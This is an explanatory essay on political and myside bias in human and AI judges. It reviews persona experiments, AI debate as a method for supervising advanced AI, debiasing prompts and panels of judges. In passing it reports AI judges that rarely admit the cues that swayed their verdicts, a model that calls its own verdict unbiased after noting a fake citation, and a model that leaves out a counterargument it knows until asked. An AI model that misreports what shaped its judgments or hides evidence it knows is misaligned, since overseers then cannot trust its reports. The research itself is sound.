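Models do give partisan answers when a prompt assigns them a party. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Dash and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, in which personas biased models in ways similar to human motivated reasoning. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) told six models to act as a neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and say how likely they would be to endorse various messages. As neutral users, the models generally did not endorse messages containing persuasion techniques. Their answers differed more when they had partisan personas, especially for those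 messages.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) put liberal or conservative biographies in the prompt and found that ratings differed between the two by an average of 0.83 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biographies, and non-responses were more frequent for conservative ones. If the missing ratings were for the most conservative biographies, the measured gap would be too small.

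These experiments measure something like an agreement gap, but the researchers created it with the prompt. They show that a model can represent both sides and will judge accordingly when told to, which is useful to know if someone plans to simulate a panel of partisan markers, or if users of a marking service can write their own prompts. They are not evidence about the model's default lean. Suppose two essays are equally good. One model scores the left-wing essay 1 point higher as a Democrat and the right-wing essay 1 point higher as a Republican. For a second model, those differences are 1.5 points and 0.5 points. The agreement gap is 1 point for both models, and either might or might not be neutral without a persona.

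A persona may not imitate a real partisan well either. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) asked an earlier version of ChatGPT to solve reasoning problems as various people. It scored on average 33% lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, because it made false assumptions about what disabled people can do. Physical disability does not make anyone worse at reasoning, so the persona reflected a stereotype. A model playing a Republican may similarly reproduce descriptions of Republicans in its training text, many of them written by their opponents. This problem also affects AI debate experiments that use personas to represent judges with particular beliefs.

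### One model in place of many people

When many teachers mark a school district's essays, their opposing political leans partly cancel out, but a single model's lean affects every essay. Using one model also makes appeals less useful. A student who appeals a mark they think is unfair may well get a second teacher with different politics, but rerunning the model will apply the same lean.

Using another company's model for the second opinion might not help much, because models from different developers seem to give similar verdicts. Agreement was high between the judges in *PoliticsBench* and between Claude and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test. Germani and Spitale's four models, from American, Chinese and French companies, agreed with each other's unlabelled texts almost as much as with their own. The clearest exception was on Taiwan, where DeepSeek's agreement averaged 92% with its own texts and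 56% with Grok 2's.

Spitale concludes, in AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, that "there is no LLM war of ideologies". The ratings support this, but they don't support the title's claim that the models are unbiased without a label, because models with the same lean would also agree with each other. On healthcare, all four wrote in favour of universal access, and two argued for a single public insurer. Many American conservatives would have given those texts much lower ratings. To find out whether the models were neutral, Germani and Spitale would have needed equally good texts arguing the other side.

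A small average lean can also hide larger leans on individual topics. If a model favours the left on climate and the right on taxes, as the reward models of 2024 did, the two may cancel across a whole exam, but students whose only political essay is about climate are still marked with a lean to the left. With human markers, the lean on a climate essay would depend partly on who marked it.

A model's uniformity makes its lean easier to measure. A researcher can have it mark a thousand matched pairs of essays in an afternoon, and the result will apply to every student whose essay the same model marks with the same prompt. Nobody can do this with a hundred teachers, and a result for one teacher would be weak evidence about the others.

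## People and AI judges given the same debates

Experiments on people usually use different arguments from experiments on AI judges, so a difference in results may come from the arguments rather than the judges. A few studies have given both the same debates, or at least debates on the same questions. Researchers can count each judge's errors when a question has a known answer, but on matters of opinion they can only compare the judges' verdicts with one another.

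### People judging claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues took 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. After screening 650 people, they recruited 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 with sceptical views. These judges heard 448 debates and 448 consultancies in total. A judge first said whether a claim was true or false. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied. The judge could question them before answering again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

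| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. The improvements given in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the advantage of debate over consultancy (71.1 − 55.9 and 69.0 − 64.3). About half of the 15.2 points comes from mainstream judges doing worse after consultancy.

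The equal gains are good news for debate, but they don't show that people set their views aside. Sceptics started only two points behind, so their general views on COVID-19 had hardly affected their initial answers. This may be because claims from mainstream science don't always go against sceptics' views. A sceptic might welcome the one about cloth masks, for example, and a keen mask-wearer might not. To measure an agreement gap, the researchers would have had to sort the claims by which group each one suited.

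The consultancy sessions come closer to measuring myside bias, if a judge's first answer to a claim counts as the prior belief. The adviser argued for that answer in about half the sessions and against it in the rest. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how often the judge ended up agreeing with the adviser.

| Adviser's position | Supports the judge's first answer | Opposes it |
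|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Wrong | 81.1% | 50.7% |

Averaging over correct and wrong advisers gives

gap = ½ [(89.6 − 74.7) + (81.1 − 50.7)] ≈ 23 percentage points

The same calculation gives 22 points for people with mainstream views and 25 for sceptics, so the two groups were about equally attached to their first answers. Kahan and colleagues found a bias of 22 points in members of the public who decided invented legal cases. The match is probably a coincidence, since the tasks have little in common. Some of the 23 points may not be bias, because a first answer can reflect real knowledge, and people may have started out right mainly on the easier claims.

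### AI judges on the same claims

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges assess the claims. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time. People were right 70.1% of the time, so all three were about equally accurate.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and could adapt to it. Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges with such personas have potential for supervising advanced AI.

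It is unclear why the personas helped. Many of them included sceptical beliefs, which shouldn't improve a judge's understanding of the science. Perhaps the longer prompt made the model evaluate the debate more carefully. If so, a persona with no opinions on COVID-19 might have worked just as well.

The personas also did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people they described. It gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptics, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. (Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree in 58% of cases.) In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

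Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in bias. One might make mistakes in both directions, while the other makes all its mistakes in favour of the sceptical side. Some errors have nothing to do with beliefs. For example, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points with changes in presentation, such as added jargon.

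### Beliefs that imply an answer

Some of the researchers who had studied AI debaters with their own opinions designed a second experiment in which the judge's prior belief mattered more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten developments in science and technology that many people have heard little about. For each, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements that follow from them.

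For example, someone who falsely believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They should find it more likely that the government funded some research and then gave up. In a debate on these two statements, one AI debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

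All the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after reading a single debate, each participant chose between the two specific statements. In the main condition, 47 people began with the true general belief and 45 with the false one. Accuracy across all 92 rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

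The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points, so the final verdicts were not clearly better than chance. Initial accuracy was also unusually low in this group, compared with 50% to 52% in the other four conditions, so some of the rise may be a return to normal. In two of those conditions, people also read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. Including their pre-discussion answers gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is more believable than one of sixteen points, and closer to the seven points that Rahman and colleagues found.

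The answer key is another weakness, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no experts checked them. For example, the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs is counted as true. A well-informed judge could reasonably have disagreed, because the answer depends on what counts as an organ.

### AI judges without an assigned belief

Five commercial models, by contrast, were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, when Carro and colleagues simply asked them which statement was correct. They had presumably learned the facts in training. Debate made a significant difference only to GPT-5.2, which improved.

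From this, the paper concludes that debate corrects people but does little for weaker AI judges. But a judge that is already right 90% of the time has few errors left to correct, so it is fairer to compare judges by the share of their errors they correct. The next table gives the counts for this comparison, calculated from the published percentages. The models judged each debate twice, once with the speeches in each order.

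| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |

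People corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and the five models together corrected 37%. People abandoned 16% of their right answers, while the models abandoned 5%. The comparison is rough, since the models made few errors and probably made them on the hardest questions. But it gives little support to the idea that AI judges are generally less likely than people to learn from a debate.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, because it abandoned more than three right answers for each wrong one it corrected. Carro and colleagues suggest that it may be too close in ability to the debaters to benefit from them. They find the same pattern in three small open models, at the other extreme of ability. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

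The small models did poorly mostly because the order of the speeches affected their verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 42.4% when the honest debater spoke second. A preference for the first speaker can make a judge much less accurate even if the judge doesn't favour any opinion. In an experiment where the same side always spoke first, this preference would be indistinguishable from a bias toward that side's opinion.

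### AI judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues put the general beliefs into the prompt so that the models would start out wrong as often as people did. They gave one copy of a model the true belief about supersonic aircraft and another copy the false one, then had both judge the same debates.

This makes it possible to calculate an agreement gap in verdicts for both people and models. The gap is the difference between how often judges with the true belief choose the true statement and how often judges with the false belief do. It would be zero if judges' beliefs made no difference to their verdicts.

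| Judge | True belief: % correct before and after | False belief: % correct before and after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 78 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 70 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 72 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 93 | 92 |
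| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 93 | 80 |

Debate narrowed the gap between people with opposite beliefs from 42 points to 26, and from 37 to 26 in the larger group of 324. Among the models, the gap after debate ranged from 68 to 94 points, and it was wider than before for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most of the models given a false belief, but it was still right only 20.2% of the time after debate.

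These models measured as about three times as biased as people, but the prompt accounts for at least part of the difference. It described the belief and told the model to respond authentically from that perspective throughout. Before the final verdict, it repeated the model's earlier answer and told the model to take it into account. It also told the model to judge only by that belief and the debate, not by general knowledge. The model could change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept answering that supersonic aircraft do not exist after reading about Concorde was therefore partly following instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-following may explain some of their results.

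GPT-5.2 judged the same debates with and without an assigned belief, and its results show how much the prompt can matter. Without an assigned belief, it corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers. With a false belief in the prompt, it corrected 6 of 165 and abandoned 28 of the 33 right answers it had started with. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because all five models had the same instructions and Gemini 2.5 Pro still corrected about a fifth of its errors.

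The models' beliefs were also stronger from the beginning. People's general beliefs matched their first choice of statement about 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models' assigned beliefs. Many of the people presumably had only a vague idea about exoplanets or nuclear fusion, so their smaller gap may reflect weaker opinions rather than fairer judgement. People with firm political views might have changed much less.

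Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards its assigned belief in debate but away from it in consultancy, where it heard a single adviser. In consultancy, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true. It may have found the two debaters about equally convincing and let the belief decide. If so, hearing both sides can make a judge rely more on what it already thinks, although debate is meant to reduce that reliance.

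In another condition, Carro and colleagues asked about a different statement on the same topic after the debate, to see whether any change in belief carried over. The gap between people with true and false beliefs again narrowed, from 42 points to 23, while Claude's gap grew from 74 to 91.

Implanting a belief in a model would make a fairer test than stating one, because the prompt would not have to mention it. Carro and colleagues tried something like this by adjusting the three small models' activations while the models processed the text. On its own, the method barely produced the false beliefs in Llama and Qwen, and it damaged Gemma's existing knowledge. Training the models on documents, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their invented Dr Anvik, might work better.

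The prompt may also explain why assigned beliefs harmed judgments much more here than in the COVID-19 study. In that study, a sceptical persona implied little about whether any particular claim was true. Here, each false belief implied a wrong answer, and the prompt barred the model from using the knowledge that would have shown the belief was false.

### The same speeches, rated by people and models

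On contested questions, researchers often use human verdicts as the standard for an AI judge. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 speeches about 76 topics, such as whether society should make more use of genetic engineering. Expert human debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems, including IBM's Project Debater and the early language model GPT-2, had produced the rest. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on how well it worked as an opening speech supporting its topic.

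Some models agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did worse, but more capable models did not always agree more closely with the raters, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was among the weaker judges.

The stronger models also tended to give lower scores than people, even when they ranked the speeches in a similar order. Qwen2.5 72B gave human speeches about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. When Sternlicht and colleagues added new speeches by GPT-4.1, all five judges they used preferred these to the human experts' speeches. The researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches for comparison.

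Qwen's low scores do not necessarily show bias. If they depended only on how a speech was written, they would affect supporters and opponents of genetic engineering equally. The main analysis considers model size, prompts and the source of each speech, but not the raters' or models' opinions on the topics, so it cannot show whether either group scored speeches higher when they agreed with them.

Close agreement with people would not rule out myside bias in a model. There are only about eight speeches per topic, so a model could take half a point off every speech in favour of genetic engineering and still rank the 631 speeches much as people do. Most of its agreement with people comes from scoring GPT-2's speeches lower than those of expert debaters. Averaging the scores of 15 raters also hides how biased each rater was.

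### Agreeing with a partisan audience

The choice of which people to compare an AI judge with matters even more when those people are strongly partisan. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 name the winners of 1,500 debates from debate.org, the site where a voter's ideology predicted about four in five votes in political debates. They excluded close results and debates in which one side had given up. GPT-4 agreed with the audience 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Two of the researchers each judged 75 debates and agreed with the audience 77% and 79% of the time.

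Liu and colleagues describe this as better than human performance. It is better at predicting a vote, although with 75 debates the human figures have a margin of error of about nine points. Predicting a vote is a different skill from judging fairly, because if conservatives outnumber liberals in an audience, a conservative judge will match the result more often than a neutral one.

Both models also favoured whoever spoke last. This bias would have raised their scores, because the last speaker usually won on debate.org. A rule that always picked the last speaker was right 67.5% of the time without considering the arguments. The two models are now long out of date, but favouring the last speaker would still raise a judge's score on this measure.

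### Changing one's mind on Reddit

On the Reddit forum Change My View, users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each matching a reply that had earned a delta with one to the same post that had not. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

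People accepted exactly half of these replies, but only because the researchers had selected them that way. The models' acceptance rates varied widely. GLM-4.7 rejected successful replies in 30.9% of all cases and accepted unsuccessful ones in 13.4%, so it accepted

50 − 30.9 + 13.4 = 32.5%

of the replies. The same calculation gives 79.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A simulated forum would therefore contain very stubborn or very agreeable users depending on which company's model played them.

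None of the models was good at picking out the replies that had worked. The best, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which in a balanced sample means it was right 59% of the time. The models agreed more with each other (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) than with the posters. Some disagreement with the posters is unavoidable, because a poster who has already changed their mind after one reply may not reward another that is equally good. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to guess which replies had earned a delta, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done.

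People were more likely to accept replies that introduced new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion were rare, but they persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. Longer original posts made both people and models harder to persuade, but the effect was more than three times as strong in the models. This may be another case of a model following its instructions, since a longer post fills more of the prompt with the opinion that the model has to defend.

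Changing the models' role had a larger effect than any of these features. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting 79.6% of replies to 20.4%. The same model can therefore look far more open-minded or far more closed-minded than people, depending on the role the prompt gives it.

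Acceptance rates do not measure an agreement gap, because every reply on the forum opposes the poster's view and there are no congenial arguments for comparison. A judge who accepts a third of the replies may be prejudiced against the other side or may have high standards for all arguments. The researchers also never asked about the models' own positions on the issues. A model that already opposed the death penalty might readily accept arguments against it while playing a supporter, and this would count as open-mindedness.

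### An early comparison of people and models

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) compared how firmly people and models held their opinions. Twenty people rated their agreement with 16 statements from −10 to 10, read a debate about each, and rated it again. On most topics, their ratings moved less than the models'. None changed their rating on abortion. They were easier to sway on misinformation about vaccines and 5G networks, and on nonsense such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

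The human and AI judges did not all read the same debates. Each model read debates between copies of itself, whereas people read debates written by GPT-4. Rennard and colleagues had picked these debates partly for their effect on GPT-4, including one that had changed its position. This selection was bound to make GPT-4 look more persuadable.

The study is mainly of historical interest because it had 20 participants and used models from 2024. It also measured changes of opinion, which are a poor indicator of bias in judging.

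### Accurate judges can still be biased

Suppose a model ignores the debate and always chooses the answer it already believed. If its beliefs are right on 90% of questions, its verdicts will be too. A person who knows nothing about the subject and relies entirely on the debate might be right 65% of the time. The model is much more accurate, but it is the only one of the two whose verdicts depend on prior beliefs.

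Gemini 3 Flash came close to this when it had no assigned belief. It changed only 6 of its 198 answers after debate and finished with 96% correct. It may have ignored the debaters, or it may have weighed their arguments and found that its first answers were right. This test can't distinguish the two because the model's first answers were nearly all correct.

The distinction matters for oversight because debate is meant for questions the judge cannot answer alone. A judge's accuracy on such questions depends on how often its beliefs are right and how much it relies on them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people would be right about 70% of the time if they all held true beliefs and about 44% if they all held false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, those figures are 93% and 8%. Relying heavily on beliefs does little harm when they are true, but it makes a judge nearly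 useless when they are false.

Contested questions have no agreed correct answers, so researchers evaluate AI judges by their agreement with people. This is a reasonable goal for a model meant to predict how an audience will react, but it is a weak test of bias because the model scores higher when its judgments reflect the audience's opinions.

The agreement gap measures the influence of opinion more directly, but few studies have measured it in both people and models. Carro and colleagues in effect did, but they compared people's own beliefs with beliefs assigned to models by a prompt. Zahraei and colleagues gave people and models the same claims, but the claims came without reasons and gave people little opportunity to show bias.

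Neither study compared how people's own opinions and a model's own opinions affect their judgments of arguments that give reasons. Deans-Browne and colleagues have published data that could be used for such a test: American readers' average ratings of short arguments on topics such as abortion. A researcher could ask a model for its position on each issue, have it rate the same arguments on the same six-point scale, and compare its bias with that of readers on either side.

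## What reduces the bias in people and in AI judges

Telling a judge to be fair is the easiest remedy for bias, but it often fails. Taber and Lodge's students still favoured their own side after repeated reminders to be objective, and telling AI judges to ignore whether they agreed with an argument did little to reduce bias in the ones that Zahraei and colleagues tested. A more specific instruction may work better, because telling people to be fair doesn't tell them what to do differently.

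### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments comparing two ways to reduce bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, both when people evaluated new evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Someone rating a study of the death penalty, for example, might ask whether the same method would have seemed as good if the results had gone the other way.

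This may be because people don't notice their own bias. According to *Bias in bias recognition*, people think existing beliefs influence others but not themselves. Someone who already feels fair sees no reason to change when asked to be fair, but can still imagine the opposite result. Choosing open-minded judges is unlikely to help as much, because in research reviewed in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, open-minded thinking predicted people's susceptibility to most biases but not to myside bias.

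There seems to be no direct replication of the well-known 1984 experiment on social issues, which makes its result less secure. Most later research is on other biases, and the three studies described here used tasks that did not involve political opinions. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, and found that listing arguments against the initial number reduced its effect, even among experts. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered inflated ratings of a supplier's costs by about a third of a standard deviation but did not significantly change ratings of its service. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* found that people who learned to think in opposites were more likely to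 discover a hidden rule.

It is also unclear why the instruction works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may split the difference between the two possibilities, or that they may feel less certain and choose a middling answer. Either could reduce the agreement gap without improving anyone's judgement. In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, the gap was 1.95 points among the most committed readers, and good arguments scored 1.45 points above appeals to authority. If an instruction moved every rating halfway to the middle of the scale, the gap would fall to about 0.98 and the effect of quality to about 0.73, so belief would still affect ratings about a third more than quality.

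### The same instruction for AI judges

The closest AI equivalent is the question "Could you be wrong?", which Hills borrowed from this research (*Could you be wrong*, 2025). Hills asked ChatGPT to explain the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options are less satisfied or fail to choose. ChatGPT described the effect and the evidence for it but left out the large meta-analysis that had found an average effect of almost zero. When Hills then asked the question, ChatGPT brought up the controversy. Other models responded similarly.

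This shows that a model may know a counterargument and leave it out until someone asks. But Hills did not have the models score arguments, and in all three demonstrations the first answer was flawed. The question might also make a model abandon correct answers, as Brown and colleagues' judges did after reading a false note.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, measured the accuracy of three AI judges in tests of seven biases, such as favouring longer answers or the answer listed first. They tried two ways to reduce each bias. In one, the prompt warned the judge about the bias. In the other, the judge made a decision, looked for signs of the bias in it and decided again. The second method improved accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias.

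The judges did worst when a wrong answer cited invented experts and the right answer cited nobody. The table shows how often they chose the right answer.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude got 106 of 500 questions wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and the second look corrected only 28. In the second look, Claude typically noted that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its original verdict unbiased. The warning seems to work better because it comes before the judge has a verdict to defend. Naming the bias also helps. When Claude looked only for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on these questions was 80.8%, barely higher than with the ordinary prompt.

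These results may not apply to myside bias. The questions had known answers, so a judge could resist a fake citation by relying on its prior knowledge. A judge with myside bias already relies too much on its prior beliefs, so the same approach could make the bias worse.

Another possible remedy, suggested by studies of anchoring in AI, is to show the judge both sides. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), several debiasing prompts barely changed the effect of a misleading number on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4's estimates came close to the unbiased answer when the prompt gave it one number above that answer and one below. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no remedy removed the bias, though reasoning reduced it most. For arguments, the equivalent would be showing the judge an equally good argument for the other side before it gives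 a score. No published study seems to have tested whether this or the 1984 instruction reduces an AI judge's agreement gap.

### Specific criteria

A marking guide, or rubric, limits what a judge can consider. David Quinn tested this on 1,549 American teachers in an experiment he describes in Education Next. Each teacher read one of two versions of a second-grade pupil's story about his weekend. The versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, suggesting a Black author, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one.

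Teachers first rated the story on a seven-step scale from far below to far above grade level, without any criteria. Of those who read about Connor, 35.3% rated it at grade level or above, compared with 30.6% of those who read about Dashawn. The same teachers then used a four-step rubric for how well the boy recounted an event. On the rubric, 37.0% of the Connor group and 36.4% of the Dashawn group gave one of the top two ratings, so the gap shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 0.6.

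The result is promising but imprecise. About 775 teachers read each version, so both gaps have a margin of error of nearly five points. The original gap is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and the rubric may have left some bias. Every teacher also used the rubric second, and Quinn acknowledges that the rubric's shorter scale could have affected the result.

Applying this to politics is an inference. A marker's politics can easily affect whether an essay's evidence seems convincing, whereas a brother's name has no bearing on whether a boy recounted his weekend in detail. Celniker's participants answered specific questions about a study's methods and were still biased. Criteria probably work best when markers can check them without deciding who is right. For example, markers could check whether the essay states an objection and replies to it.

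Writing their own criteria can make AI judges more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They counted a verdict as inconsistent if swapping the order changed which answer the model preferred. When the model wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every comparison, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. Contradictory rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0%.

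Feng and colleagues measured consistency, not political lean, so a judge that always preferred the left-wing essay would be perfectly consistent. The criteria could also be biased. For an essay on taxation, a model might award points for discussing inequality but none for discussing economic growth. A teacher can easily find this kind of bias by reading the criteria, and can correct them before marking begins.

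### Hiding the author and the conclusion

Hiding the author's name, party and nationality should prevent most bias that depends on them, in both people and AI judges. *Label Effects* (2026) found that people and language models both rely heavily on labels that identify a text as written by a human or an AI. Removing a label is more reliable than asking an AI judge whether the label influenced it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges rarely mention such cues, even when their verdicts change sharply.

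Removing an author's name does not always hide the author's race or views. In Quinn's experiment the clue to the author's race was in the story itself, and a political essay may reveal its author's views through its vocabulary or sources. An editor could rewrite the revealing passages, but this might also make the writing better or worse.

An editor can't hide which side an argument is on without removing its conclusion, but a judge can still rate some parts without knowing the side. In the argument about Roe v. Wade, for example, a judge could check the description of the ruling before learning that the writer wants abortion to be legal. The judge can decide whether the ruling supports that conclusion only after seeing both.

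Partial blinding is easier with a model than with a teacher, who can't forget an essay's conclusion after reading it. A school can send each part of the essay to the model separately, with no record of the other parts. The model may still guess the conclusion from the premises, so the school would have to check that the procedure reduces the bias.

### Why some panels cancel bias

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges can cancel out opposite biases, but not a bias that all the judges share. If a hundred AI judges each lean half a point to the left, their average does too.

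Errors that vary from essay to essay follow a similar rule. Suppose each judge's errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ². The panel is worth only as much as this number of independent judges:

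k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

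independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. The corresponding estimates for people were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which suggests that people's errors overlap less.

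Unanimous agreement among AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Neither study used political arguments.

### Votes and discussions

In their experiment on supersonic aircraft and other technologies, Carro and colleagues also tested panels. They formed the human panels afterwards by sorting individual verdicts on the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

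Most of this gain of almost 20 points comes from the debate and not the voting. In the larger sample of 324 people, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after debate. If three such people vote independently, the majority is right with probability

0.586³ + 3(0.586²)(0.414) ≈ 0.63

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting therefore added about four points. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups out of 72, too few to show that it is better.

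Voting also seems to have made verdicts depend more on prior beliefs. Groups in which most members began with a true general belief were right 83.3% of the time after debate, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most began with a false one. This gap of about 42 points is larger than the 26-point gap between individuals with true and false beliefs. There were only 36 groups of each kind, but a larger gap is to be expected because a vote discards the minority's opinion.

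The AI panels had three or seven judges, each assigned a true or false belief in the prompt. In half the panels, most judges had the true belief, and in the other half, most had the false one, so judges who followed their beliefs would have been right about half the time. When the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, their majority vote after debate was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant.

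Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, based on group decisions for the panel that had to agree and on individual answers for the rest.

| Judges | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People in small groups | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven varied AI judges | 58.3 | 64.3 |
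| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 49.0 | 44.0 |

People became more confident after discussion, but not more accurate. Only the varied AI panel improved significantly. Its members used five different models and different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

The copies of Claude tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave in 53.8% of the time. A correct minority was more likely to give in than an incorrect one, while in varied panels an incorrect minority was more likely to give in.

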